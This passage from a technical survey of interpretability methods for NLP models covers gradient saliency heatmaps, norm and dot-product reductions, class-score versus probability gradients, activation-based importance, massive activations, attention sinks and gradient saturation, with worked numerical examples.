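The Naive Bayes classifier scored 83.04% on full reviews. Discarding at least four-fifths of the sentences therefore lowered its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, or 50 reviews out of 25,000, whereas random selection lowered it by almost ten points. Using only the first and last sentences gave 68.62%, worse than using two sentences picked at random. Denil and colleagues explain that many reviewers begin by saying where they saw the film or by summarising the plot, and their network consistently left out these sentences.

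Small differences in the table deserve little weight. In the June version of the experiment, Denil and colleagues reported 83.53% for the top half, which is above the result for full reviews and 0.8 points above the December figure. The advantage over random selection appears in both versions and is far too large for such variation to explain.

The test shows that the extracted sentences are sufficient for another classifier, but not that the convolutional network used them. Naive Bayes does well on any sentence with plenty of opinionated words, so a program that looked up such words in a list might extract equally good sentences without using a network. As in the ImageNet localisation task, a faithful map could also score badly, for instance if the network recognised hostile reviews by their exclamation marks.

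In the comparison with the shallow network, both columns use the same saliency method, so the gap of 3.1 points on the top fifth reflects a difference between the networks. Denil and colleagues compared the method with only one alternative on the same network, which was choosing sentences at random. Their experiment is good evidence that gradients in a text classifier carry usable information about sentences, but much weaker evidence about whether the dot product is the best way to extract it.

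### Heatmaps of recurrent networks

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) used gradients in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* to study how recurrent networks, then standard for text, combine words into the meaning of a sentence. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a hidden state after each. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates, learned multipliers that control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new word to let in. A bidirectional LSTM reads the sentence forwards and backwards.

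Li and colleagues trained three networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences in which people had labelled the sentiment of every phrase. The simple recurrent network classified 85.0% of sentences correctly as positive or negative, the LSTM 87.0% and the bidirectional LSTM 87.8%. The researchers plotted the values of the networks' units. They also approximated the class score by a linear function near the input, as Simonyan and colleagues had done, but with embeddings in place of pixels.

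The saliency of a dimension is the absolute value of its derivative. For the sentiment networks, Li and colleagues plotted these values as heatmaps with a row for each word and a column for each of the 60 dimensions, without reducing them to one score per word. An important word appears as a bright row.

For "I hate the movie", the saliency maps of all three networks had a bright row for "hate". The simple recurrent network also gave noticeable saliency to other words, the LSTM gave them less, and the bidirectional LSTM gave them almost none. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the gates, which can filter out irrelevant words, and they connect the sharper focus with the LSTM's success.

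The longer sentence "I hate the movie that I saw last night" tested whether an early word would still stand out. In a network that reads from left to right, the gradient for "hate" passes back through an update for every later word, and each update multiplies it by further slopes. If those slopes averaged 0.5, seven updates would leave less than 1% of the gradient. This is the vanishing gradient problem, and it could make a word look unimportant because it comes early. However, "hate" still stood out seven or eight steps from the end, and all three networks classified the sentence correctly. The simple recurrent network again gave too much weight to words unrelated to sentiment.

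These heatmaps illustrate the method but don't test it. Li and colleagues chose sentences in which "hate" plainly determines the sentiment, so readers would expect it to be bright, and they had no independent measurement of what the networks used. A third sentence, with a clause beginning "though", produced a map that conflicted with the simple network's prediction. The link between sharp focus and accuracy also rests on only three networks, which differ in more than their heatmaps.

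Li and colleagues define saliency as a derivative of the class score, but their heatmaps plot derivatives of the loss. When the loss is computed with the true label, its gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident in that label, so one network's map can be dimmer than another's even if both rely on "hate" equally. This affects comparisons of absolute brightness between networks, but not comparisons of rows within one heatmap.

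### A separate map for each generated word

Li and colleagues also applied gradients to a network that generates text, a sequence-to-sequence model of the kind then used for machine translation. One LSTM, the encoder, converts the source sentence into a vector, and another, the decoder, generates an output sentence word by word. To keep the results easy to read, Li and colleagues trained the model as an autoencoder, which reproduces its input sentence. They used 4 million English sentences with an average length of 22.5 words.

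A decoder makes a prediction for every word it outputs, rather than one per text as a classifier does, so each output word needs its own map. At each step, Li and colleagues ran a backward pass to every source word and every word already output. They averaged the absolute derivatives over the 1,000 dimensions of each word's vector to get one value per word.

When the decoder was about to write "hate", the source words around "hate" had the largest values, and the same was true of "movie" and "plot". The network had learned to align output with input without being given an alignment. As the output grew longer, the values for the source words fell and those for the words already written rose. By the time the decoder reached "boring", the output words "plot" and "is" had higher values than "boring" in the source. Li and colleagues conclude that the source loses influence as decoding proceeds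 and that the decoder increasingly relies on what usually follows the preceding words.

That conclusion holds for sensitivity but is doubtful for contribution. Many adjectives can follow "the plot is", so if the decoder reliably reproduces "boring", it presumably gets much of that information from the source. A small gradient there means slight changes to the source embedding would hardly affect the prediction. It doesn't measure how much the prediction would change if the source contained a different adjective, which one could test by replacing the word and rerunning the model.

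### Reducing a gradient to one number

By 2016 researchers had several ways to reduce the gradient at an embedding to one score. Simonyan and colleagues had taken the maximum across colour channels. According to *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), later work on text used the L1 norm, the L2 norm, the plain mean and the dot product. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. It ranks words exactly as Li and colleagues' average does, because that average is the same sum divided by the number of dimensions.

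These choices can produce quite different rankings. Consider three words with two-dimensional embeddings:

- Word A has embedding (1, −1) and gradient (2, 2).
- Word B has embedding (2, 1) and gradient (1, −0.5).
- Word C has embedding (0.5, 1) and gradient (2, −2).

| Reduction | Calculation | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Largest absolute derivative | 2 | 1 | 2 | A and C, then B |
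| L1 norm | Sum of absolute derivatives | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | A and C, then B |
| L2 norm | Square root of the sum of squares | 2.83 | 1.12 | 2.83 | A and C, then B |
| Mean | Sum of derivatives, divided by 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Dot product | Derivatives times embedding values, summed | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | B, A, C |

B ranks last under all three measures of size but first under the dot product. Taking absolute values, as Denil and colleagues did, makes the dot products 0, 1.5 and 1 for A, B and C, which moves C ahead of A. A program that displayed only the top word could highlight A or B, or C when it ties with A, depending on the one line of code that computes the score.

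Word A shows how the L2 norm differs from the dot product. Its gradient is long but at right angles to its embedding. Moving the embedding by 0.1 in the direction of the gradient would raise the output by about 0.28, but slightly stretching or shrinking the embedding would not change the output. The L2 norm measures the largest effect that a small step of fixed length can have in any direction, so it measures sensitivity. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) justifies its scores for the input tokens of large language models on the same grounds. The dot product measures only the effect of moving the embedding along the line between it and zero, so it estimates contribution with the zero vector as the reference.

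The mean is harder to justify, because derivatives of opposite sign cancel. C's gradient is as long as A's, yet its mean is zero. The mean also depends on the axes of the embedding space, which are arbitrary because one could rotate every embedding by 45 degrees and adjust the network's first layer to undo the rotation without changing any of the model's outputs. This would change A's gradient from (2, 2) to (2.83, 0), so its mean would fall from 2 to 1.41, while C's mean would fall from 0 to −1.41. The maximum and the L1 norm also change under rotation, but the L2 norm and the dot product do not, which is a good reason to prefer them.

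*Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* scored words by the squared L2 norm of their gradients in a network that sorted newsgroup posts into twenty topics. Squaring leaves the ranking unchanged and makes the word scores add up to the squared length of the whole gradient. Because these scores are never negative, they can show that a word affects a class score but not whether it is evidence for or against the class. In a post about space, for example, the word "ride" came out as mildly important for topics other than motorcycles. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the words and keeps the sign, gave "ride" a strongly negative score for those topics.

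Some of the early papers cite each other as though these scores were interchangeable. Bansal and colleagues based their tool on the work of Denil and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, but they scored words by the norm of the gradient. Neither earlier group had done this, unless the average over dimensions in the autoencoder counts as an L1 norm. Bansal and colleagues' network recommended scientific papers by predicting a given user's rating of a given paper. In the abstract of a well-known statistics paper, phrases such as "maximum likelihood" and "iteratively reweighted least squares" scored high, and punctuation and common function words scored low. The map looks sensible, but it is a single example, and the dot product might have ranked the same words differently.

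When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the token scores need a second reduction, to a single score for the word. *ABLE*, which computes the dot product for 239 language models with different tokenizers, spreads each token's score evenly over its characters and then adds up the scores of each word's characters. If the two halves of a word score 0.6 and −0.2, the word scores 0.4. Addition suits the dot product, because the estimated effect of removing both tokens is the sum of the two estimates. Adding norms works less well, because two tokens with large gradient norms may push the output in opposite directions, which the sum hides.

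### Class scores or probabilities for text

Whichever reduction one chooses, the ranking can also depend on whether the gradient is taken of a class score or a probability. Poerner and colleagues list both as variants of every gradient method they test. Whether the two rankings can differ depends on how many class scores the model has.

Many models with two classes have a single output z, which they convert to a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The chain rule gives

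∇p = p(1 − p)∇z.

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every word in the text. At p = 0.95 it is 0.0475, so all the scores become about twenty times smaller and their order stays the same. This holds for every reduction in the table, because multiplying a gradient by a positive number multiplies the resulting score by the same number.

Other two-class models have two outputs and a softmax. Tixier explains that a sigmoid model is equivalent to a softmax model in which one of the two class scores is always zero. If neither is fixed at zero, the gradient of the first class's probability is

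∇p₁ = p₁p₂(∇z₁ − ∇z₂).

With two classes, the gradient of the first class's probability is a rescaled gradient of the score difference, z₁ − z₂, so it can rank words differently from the gradient of z₁ alone. If increasing a feature of a word raises z₁ by 1 and z₂ by 3, the feature appears in a map of z₁ as evidence for the first class, even though increasing it makes that class less likely.

With any number of classes, the derivative of the softmax leads to

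∇p_c = p_c Σ_k p_k(∇z_c − ∇z_k).

The sum runs over all the other classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same relation for Grad-CAM, a method that makes heatmaps from a network's inner layers. The gradient of a probability compares the chosen class with every other class and gives more weight to the more likely ones. These weights come from the prediction, so they vary from text to text, and no single class score or difference of two scores will always produce the same word ranking as the probability.

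For example, suppose a classifier gives a post probabilities of 0.6 for space, 0.3 for medicine and 0.1 for motorcycles, and, for simplicity, that embeddings have only one dimension. The derivatives of the three class scores, in that order, are 2, 2 and 1 for "launch" and 1, −1 and 0 for "orbit". "Launch" ranks first by the space score, with a derivative of 2 against 1. The derivative of the space probability depends on how much the space score's derivative exceeds those of the other two scores, weighted by their classes' probabilities. It is 0.6 × (0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.06 for "launch" and 0.6 × (0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.42 for "orbit". The order reverses because "launch" raises the score for medicine as much as the score for space.

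*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) gives a further argument against class scores. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if the amount depends on the input. For example, a network might add the same quantity to every score, with that quantity growing with the word "the". Every class score would then have a large gradient at "the", although the word has no effect on any decision. Lerma and Lucas add that training the same design twice could produce two networks that agree on all probabilities near a given input but have very different class-score maps. The argument proves only that such cases are possible, and they may not be common. The 2020 paper also leaves open why the gradients of real networks look so meaningful.

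Probabilities have the opposite weakness, since their gradients nearly vanish when the network is confident. Lerma and Lucas generally recommend probabilities, except for methods affected by these vanishing gradients. Taking the logarithm of the probability does not solve the problem, because its gradient, ∇p_c/p_c, gives the same ranking and still approaches zero as p_c approaches 1. In a two-class model, the difference between the class scores avoids both problems. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the difference unchanged, and its gradient does not shrink merely because the network is confident. Denil and colleagues' inverted label gives a gradient close to that of the difference, 0.95 times as large when the probability is 0.95.

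Experiments that compare gradients of the class score with gradients of the class probability need a measure that does not favour either in advance. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) re-examined an image study that had judged maps by how much they affected the class probability. The reviewers considered it obvious that gradients of the probability would do better on that measure.

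## Reading importance from the size of activations, 2015 to 2026

Looking for large activations is the way to find important words that takes the least compute, because it needs only a forward pass and no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus had studied image networks this way, by finding the photographs that activated a feature map most strongly. From 2015, researchers tried the same approach on text.

### Plots of unit values

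Li and colleagues plotted activations before presenting gradient heatmaps in the same paper. Their sentiment networks represented a word, phrase or sentence as a vector of 60 values, each drawn as a coloured bar in the plots. Comparing the bars for two phrases shows which units respond to a change in wording.

Intensifiers such as "a lot", "so much" and "incredibly" strengthened the values of a few units. Negation had a less regular effect, although some units consistently changed sign. Li and colleagues plotted the phrases so that those with similar vectors were close together. "Not good" and "not nice" appeared among the negative words, and "not bad" was also closer to the negative words than to the positive ones. If the network had treated "not" as a simple reversal, "not bad" would have been with the positive words, so the network had apparently learned something about particular combinations.

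Li and colleagues also plotted an LSTM's vector after each word of two sentences with opposite sentiment, each containing a clause that began with "though". The difference between the two vectors shrank when the LSTM read the final words, "interesting" and "boring", which suggests that the two clauses in each sentence compete to determine its sentiment. Many of the 60 values stayed close to zero throughout, so only a few units distinguished the sentences.

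These plots help a researcher see how a network combines words, but they do not give each word a score. For that, Li and colleagues proposed measuring how far a word's embedding lies from the average embedding of the sentence. They plotted the squared difference for each dimension, and adding these up gives one number per word:

score of word i = ‖e_i − ē‖²,

where e_i is the word's embedding and ē is the mean over the sentence. Suppose "hate", "the" and "movie" have the embeddings (1.5, −0.9), (0, 0) and (0.3, 0). The mean is (0.6, −0.3), and the scores are 1.17 for "hate", 0.45 for "the" and 0.18 for "movie". The reasoning behind the score is that training should push the embeddings of telling words away from the rest, so that they still stand out after many layers of computation. In the example Li and colleagues plotted, the sentiment words did stand out.

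They acknowledge that the score applies only when the network learns its embeddings from scratch for the task, because embeddings from elsewhere were not trained to distinguish the words that matter for it. They also say it is unclear how well the score captures the way neighbouring words combine. In fact, it cannot capture word order at all. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have opposite sentiments but contain the same words, so each word gets the same score in both. In the small example above, "the" also outranks "movie" despite having an embedding of zeros, because "hate" has pulled the mean away from zero.

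### Colouring text by one cell

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel's source code. An LSTM stores information in memory cells. Karpathy and colleagues examined one cell at a time, colouring each character of a text by the cell's value after the network had read that character, from red for −1 to blue for +1.

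Some cells had an obvious role. One started each line at a high value and decayed with each character until the next line break, so it effectively measured the length of the line. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the condition of an "if" statement, and one grew stronger as code became more deeply indented. The quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training passed gradients back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that it learned from short quotations and generalised to longer ones. Only about 5% of cells had such a role, and most of the rest followed no pattern that a person could name.

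A coloured text of this kind shows where a cell is on. It does not show which characters mattered to a prediction, and the design of the LSTM makes the difference plain. The rest of the network reads a cell's value c only after an output gate o has multiplied it:

h = o × tanh(c).

When a cell's output gate is near zero, the cell has almost no effect on the prediction of the next character, even at its maximum value. Karpathy and colleagues found no cell whose gate was always open or always closed, so the same cell value can matter at one character and not at another.

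Choosing cells by eye also makes it easy to find patterns that are not there. Earlier plots had contained some interpretable patterns but also a good deal of noise, so Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, a tool that makes the search more systematic. The user selects a phrase and sets a threshold, and the tool finds the units whose values exceed the threshold over that phrase. It then searches a large collection of text for other passages in which the same units are on, and displays them with annotations such as parts of speech. A user who suspects that certain units mark noun phrases can check whether the matches are mostly noun phrases, and drop the idea if they are not.

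Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, concluded that plots were not enough even for a recurrent network with 15 units. Their network read arithmetic expressions such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )" one symbol at a time and predicted the answer. After reading "three", it would hold 8 if it worked out the inner bracket first, or 2 if it kept a running total. Hupkes and colleagues trained small "diagnostic classifiers" to predict these quantities from the hidden state, and the results fitted the running total better. Such information can be spread over many units with moderate activations, where a search for large values would miss it.

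### Politeness cues from activation clusters

The most productive early use of activations on text was suggesting hypotheses for researchers to test in another way. Aubakirova and Bansal (2016), in *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*, trained a convolutional network to classify requests as polite or impolite. The requests came from Wikipedia editors and users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The network slid 225 filters over each request, 75 for each window size of three, four and five words, and kept the largest value from each filter. A final layer turned these values into probabilities.

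Aubakirova and Bansal borrowed activation clustering, a technique from object detection. For each unit, they collected the Wikipedia requests that activated it most and read them to see what they had in common. Many clusters matched cues that linguists had already described, such as compliments ("nice work so far on your rewrite") and blunt questions. Some refined a known cue. One unit responded specifically to "thanks for", and another responded to "can you" followed later by "please", as well as to the more familiar "could you" and "would you".

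Two clusters matched no cue on the existing list. One contained requests with indefinite pronouns such as "something" and "somebody", as in "am i missing something here?" The other contained requests with emphatic punctuation, such as "now???" or a trailing ellipsis. Both cues were associated with impoliteness. Requests with emphatic punctuation averaged −0.71 on the original data set's politeness scale, well below the −0.43 of the most impolite cue already known. Those with indefinite pronouns averaged a mild −0.13.

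To test whether the new cues were useful, Aubakirova and Bansal added them to an older classifier that relied on features designed by linguists. They compared this classifier with the network and with a simple classifier that used only word counts.

| Classifier | Wikipedia | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 80.9% | 64.6% |
| Linguists' features | 82.6% | 65.2% |
| Linguists' features, revised | 83.8% | 65.7% |
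| Convolutional network | 85.8% | 66.4% |

On Wikipedia, the revision closed 1.2 points of the 3.2-point gap between the older classifier and the network. Aubakirova and Bansal also removed five older pronoun features because their activations and gradients were weaker than those of the new pronoun feature. They attribute about half of the improvement to this removal. The new cues therefore account for roughly 0.6 points on Wikipedia, a little under a fifth of the gap.

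The gain is modest, but the test doesn't depend on anyone finding the clusters convincing. It shows that the cues help predict politeness, but not that the network relied on them, since a unit can respond to "somebody" without affecting the answer. The evidence on whether the network relied on them comes from the gradient, which was relatively large at "somebody" in a request that Aubakirova and Bansal examined. The clusters also describe a unit's behaviour over thousands of requests, so they cannot by themselves explain why the network called a particular request rude.

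### Why a large activation may not matter

A unit's effect on the output depends on its outgoing weights as well as its value. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of two units with values 10 and 1 and output weights 0 and 5:

S = 0 × 10 + 5 × 1 = 5.

The first unit has the larger activation, but the entire score comes from the second. Large activations can also cancel. If two units both have an activation of 10, with weights of 3 and −3, they add 30 and −30 to the score, for a net contribution of zero. Multiplying each activation by the gradient of the score with respect to it corrects for the weights, and researchers have applied this product at the inner layers of generative models.

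The size of an activation is also partly arbitrary. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation ten times as large but leaves the network's output unchanged for every text. Two networks that behave identically can therefore produce different activation maps, whereas the gradient with respect to the input embeddings is the same for both.

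Large activations may still happen to matter in a particular trained network. Koupaee and Wang (2018) tested this on a small convolutional network in *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP*. Each of its 100 filters covered a single word, so every word had 100 activations, and the network kept each filter's largest value across the sentence. They averaged the activations for each part of speech over a test set and did the same with gradient saliency. For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, both methods ranked adjectives first, followed by adverbs, nouns, verbs and numerals, and they agreed on the first nine of twelve categories. For distinguishing opinions from plot descriptions, both ranked pronouns first.

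Koupaee and Wang also considered the objection that the final layer might give low weights to the most active words. They plotted the layer's weights for an example sentence and found that these agreed with the activations. The network's design favours such agreement, because only one layer follows the filters and a word needs a large activation to influence the result at all, since the network keeps only the largest value of each filter. The match is still imperfect. The heatmaps show absolute values, so a strongly negative activation looks important even though the network discards it if another word has a larger value. Averages over parts of speech can also agree while the rankings within individual sentences differ. There is much less reason to expect agreement in a transformer, where dozens of layers can separate a hidden state from the output.

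### Massive activations

In large language models, the largest activations have little to do with the content of the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, examined the hidden states of Meta's 2023 model LLaMA2-7B. With a short sentence as input, a middle layer held about 40,000 values with a median size of about 0.2. At most four were what the researchers call massive activations, meaning values that exceed 100 and are at least roughly 1,000 times the median of their hidden state. The largest reached 2,622. In Mixtral-8x7B the largest was 7,100 against a median of 0.3, and in LLaMA2-70B some exceeded 15,000.

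Massive activations always occur in the same few coordinates of the hidden state and on predictable tokens, which vary by model:

- In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, they occur only on the first token, whatever it is.
- In LLaMA2-7B, they also occur on the first full stop or line break.
- In Mixtral-8x7B, LLaMA2-70B and several others, they occur on the first token, on punctuation and on some words with little meaning, such as "and", "from" and "of".

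A single very large activation can dominate any score based on the length of a token's hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, the hidden state has 4,096 values per token. If they all had the median size of 0.2, the vector would have a length of about 13. One token has a value of 2,622, so its vector has a length of at least 2,622, about 200 times as long. A heatmap of these lengths would show one or two bright tokens, typically the first token and a full stop, and the rest of the text would look dark.

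To test whether the model depends on those tokens, Sun and colleagues changed the massive activations at the layer where these values first appear, let the rest of the computation run as usual, and measured the results. One measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better.

| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five question sets |
|---|---|---|
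| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting four massive activations to zero destroyed the model's performance, while zeroing four activations of median size had no effect. But replacing each massive activation with its average over 100 other texts made almost no difference. The largest one averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so its value is nearly the same whatever the model reads. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work like bias terms, the constants that a network adds regardless of its input.

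Massive activations are therefore vital to the model but carry almost no information about the input text. They matter more than anything else in the hidden state when measured against a baseline of zero, but not at all when measured against their usual value. The usual value is the sensible baseline for explaining why the model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt, because a constant cannot explain why two prompts get different answers.

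*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to a single layer in each model family it examines. In Alibaba's Qwen3-4B (2025), this is layer 7. Before that layer, the first token's hidden state is about as large as any other token's. Within it, a normalisation step enlarges the coordinates that the feed-forward network responds to, and that network, which processes each token separately, then makes the result hundreds of times larger. Later layers add to the hidden state without replacing it, so the huge values persist almost to the end of the model.

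Qwen3-4B does not put a special start token in front of its input, so the first token is an ordinary word of the prompt. Shi and colleagues compared prompts from different tasks and found that after layer 7 the first token's hidden state had almost the same length and direction in all of them. The missing start token makes the problem harder to fix in a saliency map, because the enormous score falls on a real word as a result of its position. When a model adds its own start token, a program can leave that token out of the display.

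### Attention sinks

Massive activations are closely connected with attention, the step in which a transformer moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes weights that add up to 1 and uses them to form a weighted sum of vectors derived from the tokens. Much of the weight falls on tokens with no relevant content, called attention sinks, although people often read the weights as a measure of which words the model is using. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of sinks and reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. In BERT, the sinks are mostly the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the boundaries between passages.

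Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations from layer 3 onwards, just after those activations appear. Shi and colleagues saw the same sequence in Qwen3-4B, where the attention sink becomes prominent in the layer after the massive activation forms.

According to Su and colleagues, a common explanation is that an attention head's weights must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant to it. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that attending to the first token is useful because it stops tokens from mixing so much that their hidden states become alike. In a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of all attention goes to the start token. When the researchers removed the start token from a prompt for Gemma 7B, changing one word, for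 example from "greatest" to "best", had effects that spread much further through the other tokens' hidden states.

An attention sink can absorb attention with little effect on a head's output because the vector it adds to that output is short. Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with a head in Gemma 7B that acts when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. The start token's vector was the shortest available to this head, and the apostrophe's was the longest. In such a model, the start token therefore ranks at the top by hidden-state length and attention weight, but near the bottom by the size of the vector it adds to a head's output.

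Removing sinks entirely harms performance. Shi and colleagues blanked part of the first token's hidden state before it entered attention in Qwen3-4B, choosing the coordinates that normalisation enlarges most. Blanking 10% of the coordinates raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 64.4% to 64.9%, but blanking all of them without retraining reduced it to 37.9%. As with massive activations, the model depends on the sink, but the meaning of the word in that position contributes little.

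### Ranking words by vector length in BERT

In May 2026, Ghosh and colleagues proposed measuring a token's importance by the length of its hidden-state vector in the eighth layer of BERT-Base. BERT is smaller and older than LLaMA and has no values as extreme, but the measure performs poorly on the paper's own examples. In a question about Canada's prime minister, "of" scores almost as high as "minister". In a question about France's president, the question mark scores higher than "France", and the scores of all the words are within 4% of one another.

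Ghosh and colleagues give a second set of layer-8 scores for the question about Canada when they compare layer 8 with layer 9. The two sets should be identical, because BERT's computation involves no randomness after training. "Canada" has the same score in both, but most of the other words have different scores, and Ghosh and colleagues do not explain why.

| Token | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
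| prime | 21.98 | 20.42 |
| minister | 21.41 | 20.36 |
| Canada | 21.40 | 21.40 |
| of | 21.38 | 20.89 |
| the | 20.36 | 19.93 |
| ? | 10.91 | 19.85 |

The discrepancies are large enough to change which tokens count as important. Ghosh and colleagues classify a token as important if its score is above the 75th percentile for the sentence. This rule selects "prime", "minister" and "Canada" from the first set, with "of" just below the threshold. From the second set, it selects "of" and leaves out "minister".

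The scores are so close together largely because BERT normalises each token's vector at the end of every layer. This layer normalisation shifts and scales the token's 768 values to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives every vector the same length, √768, or about 27.7. The layer then multiplies each value by a learned number and adds another, using the same numbers for every token. Differences in length therefore depend only on how a token's normalised values combine with these learned numbers, and the calculation includes no measure of the token's importance.

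In models such as LLaMA, hidden states can differ in length, but a normalisation step removes the difference before each attention or feed-forward step. Doubling the length of a token's hidden state would not change the input that the next step receives from it. Length still affects the running sum, where a long vector is harder for later layers to change.

Ghosh and colleagues also measured how far hidden states move when "day" is replaced with "walk" and "park" with "beach" in "Enjoying a beautiful day at the park!" The hidden states for the replaced words moved most, by 17.8 and 15.8. Among the unchanged words, "at" moved by 8.9 and "beautiful" by 7.1, which does not suggest that this layer responds most strongly to content words. More importantly, neither experiment examines BERT's output. Ghosh and colleagues never remove a high-scoring word to see whether a prediction changes, so there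 is no evidence that their scores are faithful to anything BERT does.

### Vector lengths that take later weights into account

Vector length is more informative when researchers measure it after the network has applied its weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, did this for attention. They write the output of a head at position i as

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j),

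where α_ij is the attention weight on token j and f(x_j) is that token's vector after the head has transformed it. They score token j by the length of the whole term, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, which is what the head actually adds. If a separator token has a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 1, it scores 0.8. A word with a weight of only 0.2 but a vector of length 8 scores 1.6, so the word contributes more despite getting a quarter of the attention.

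Earlier studies had found large attention weights on separator tokens, full stops and commas. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT-Base and found that these tokens' transformed vectors were short enough to cancel most of the effect of the large weights. For separators, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69. Rarer words had longer transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length, whereas attention weights had almost no relation to rarity. BERT appears to reduce the influence of common words by shortening their vectors rather than by giving them smaller attention weights.

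Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers to translate German into English and matched each English word to the German word with the highest score. They then computed an error rate by comparing these matches with ones marked by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights alone and 25.0% with the lengths of the weighted vectors. The vector lengths also did better than a gradient-based method and fast_align, a standard alignment program with an error rate of 28.4%, but worse than another program, GIZA++, at 21.0%. The best layer was also the one with the largest average score, so a user could have picked it without knowing the correct matches.

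Kobayashi and colleagues point out that a plain gradient, like an attention weight, leaves out the size of the input. Their own score includes it, as gradient times input does, but covers only one step of the computation, a token's contribution to a head's output. This can differ from the token's contribution to a class score, because a long vector may be cancelled by another in the same sum, and the result may have little effect on later layers.

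The length of a word's embedding can also indicate how informative the word is in general. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, studied word2vec embeddings, which come from training a model to predict the words that occur near a given word. They define the information gain of a word w as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much seeing w changes the probabilities of the words around it:

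KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) log [p(w′|w) / p(w′)].

Here p(w′) is the overall frequency of a neighbouring word w′, and p(w′|w) is its frequency near w. Suppose there are only two neighbours, each with an overall frequency of 0.5. If their frequencies near w are 0.9 and 0.1, the information gain is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If their frequencies near w are still 0.5 each, the gain is zero. In a corpus of 17 million words, "the" had an information gain of 0.04, and "stenella", a genus of dolphins, had 10.24.

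The squared length of a word's embedding rose almost in proportion to its information gain. Among words that occurred more than 1,000 times, a straight line accounted for 83% of the variation. A word seen only a few times has an unusual set of neighbours partly by chance, which complicates the comparison. When Oyama and colleagues corrected for this, both measures still helped identify keywords and proper nouns.

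They also extend the theory to the hidden states from which a language model predicts words. Here the information gain is approximately half the squared length of an adjusted hidden state, not of the raw one. The first adjustment subtracts the average hidden state, which removes anything that is the same for every text, as massive activations nearly are. The second rescales the vector according to how much the output weights of different words vary in each direction. A coordinate with the same output weight for every word cannot change the probabilities, so the rescaling removes it, however large its value.

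Information gain measures how much the model's word predictions at one position differ from its average predictions. It does not depend on the answer that a user wants explained. The name of an obscure actor in a film review can have very high information gain and no effect on whether a classifier labels the review positive or negative.

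## What a derivative misses in a sentence, and the corrections proposed from 2016

Li and colleagues reported a failure of gradient saliency in the same paper as their heatmaps. They gave their sentiment networks the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The simple recurrent network correctly called the sentence very negative, but its map highlighted only the second clause, which would lead a reader to expect a positive label.

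The researchers then gave the network "though the plot is interesting" on its own, and it confidently classified the clause as positive. Adding the first clause had changed the answer to very negative, so the network must have used that clause, and the map failed to show this. The gradient may still have been accurate, because small changes to the embedding of "hate" might have had little effect on the output. In that case, the map measured sensitivity fairly but was a bad measure of contribution, which is what most readers think it shows.

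Li and colleagues attributed the failure to nonlinearity. They wrote that first derivatives give only a rough approximation and may not suffice for a highly nonlinear network. Nonlinearity takes several forms in a sentence, and a correction for one often does not help with another.

### Saturation

Suppose a review contains two damning words, "dull" and "tedious", and either one is enough to convince the network. Let a and b equal 1 when the words are present and 0 when they are absent:

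S = min(1, a + b).

At a = b = 1, the sum is 2, and S stops rising once the sum reaches 1. A slight change to either input leaves S at 1, so both derivatives are zero, and so is gradient times input. Occlusion also gives each word a score of zero, because removing only "dull" or only "tedious" leaves S at min(1, 1) = 1. All three methods therefore score both words at zero, even though they are the only words that matter and removing both takes S from 1 to 0.

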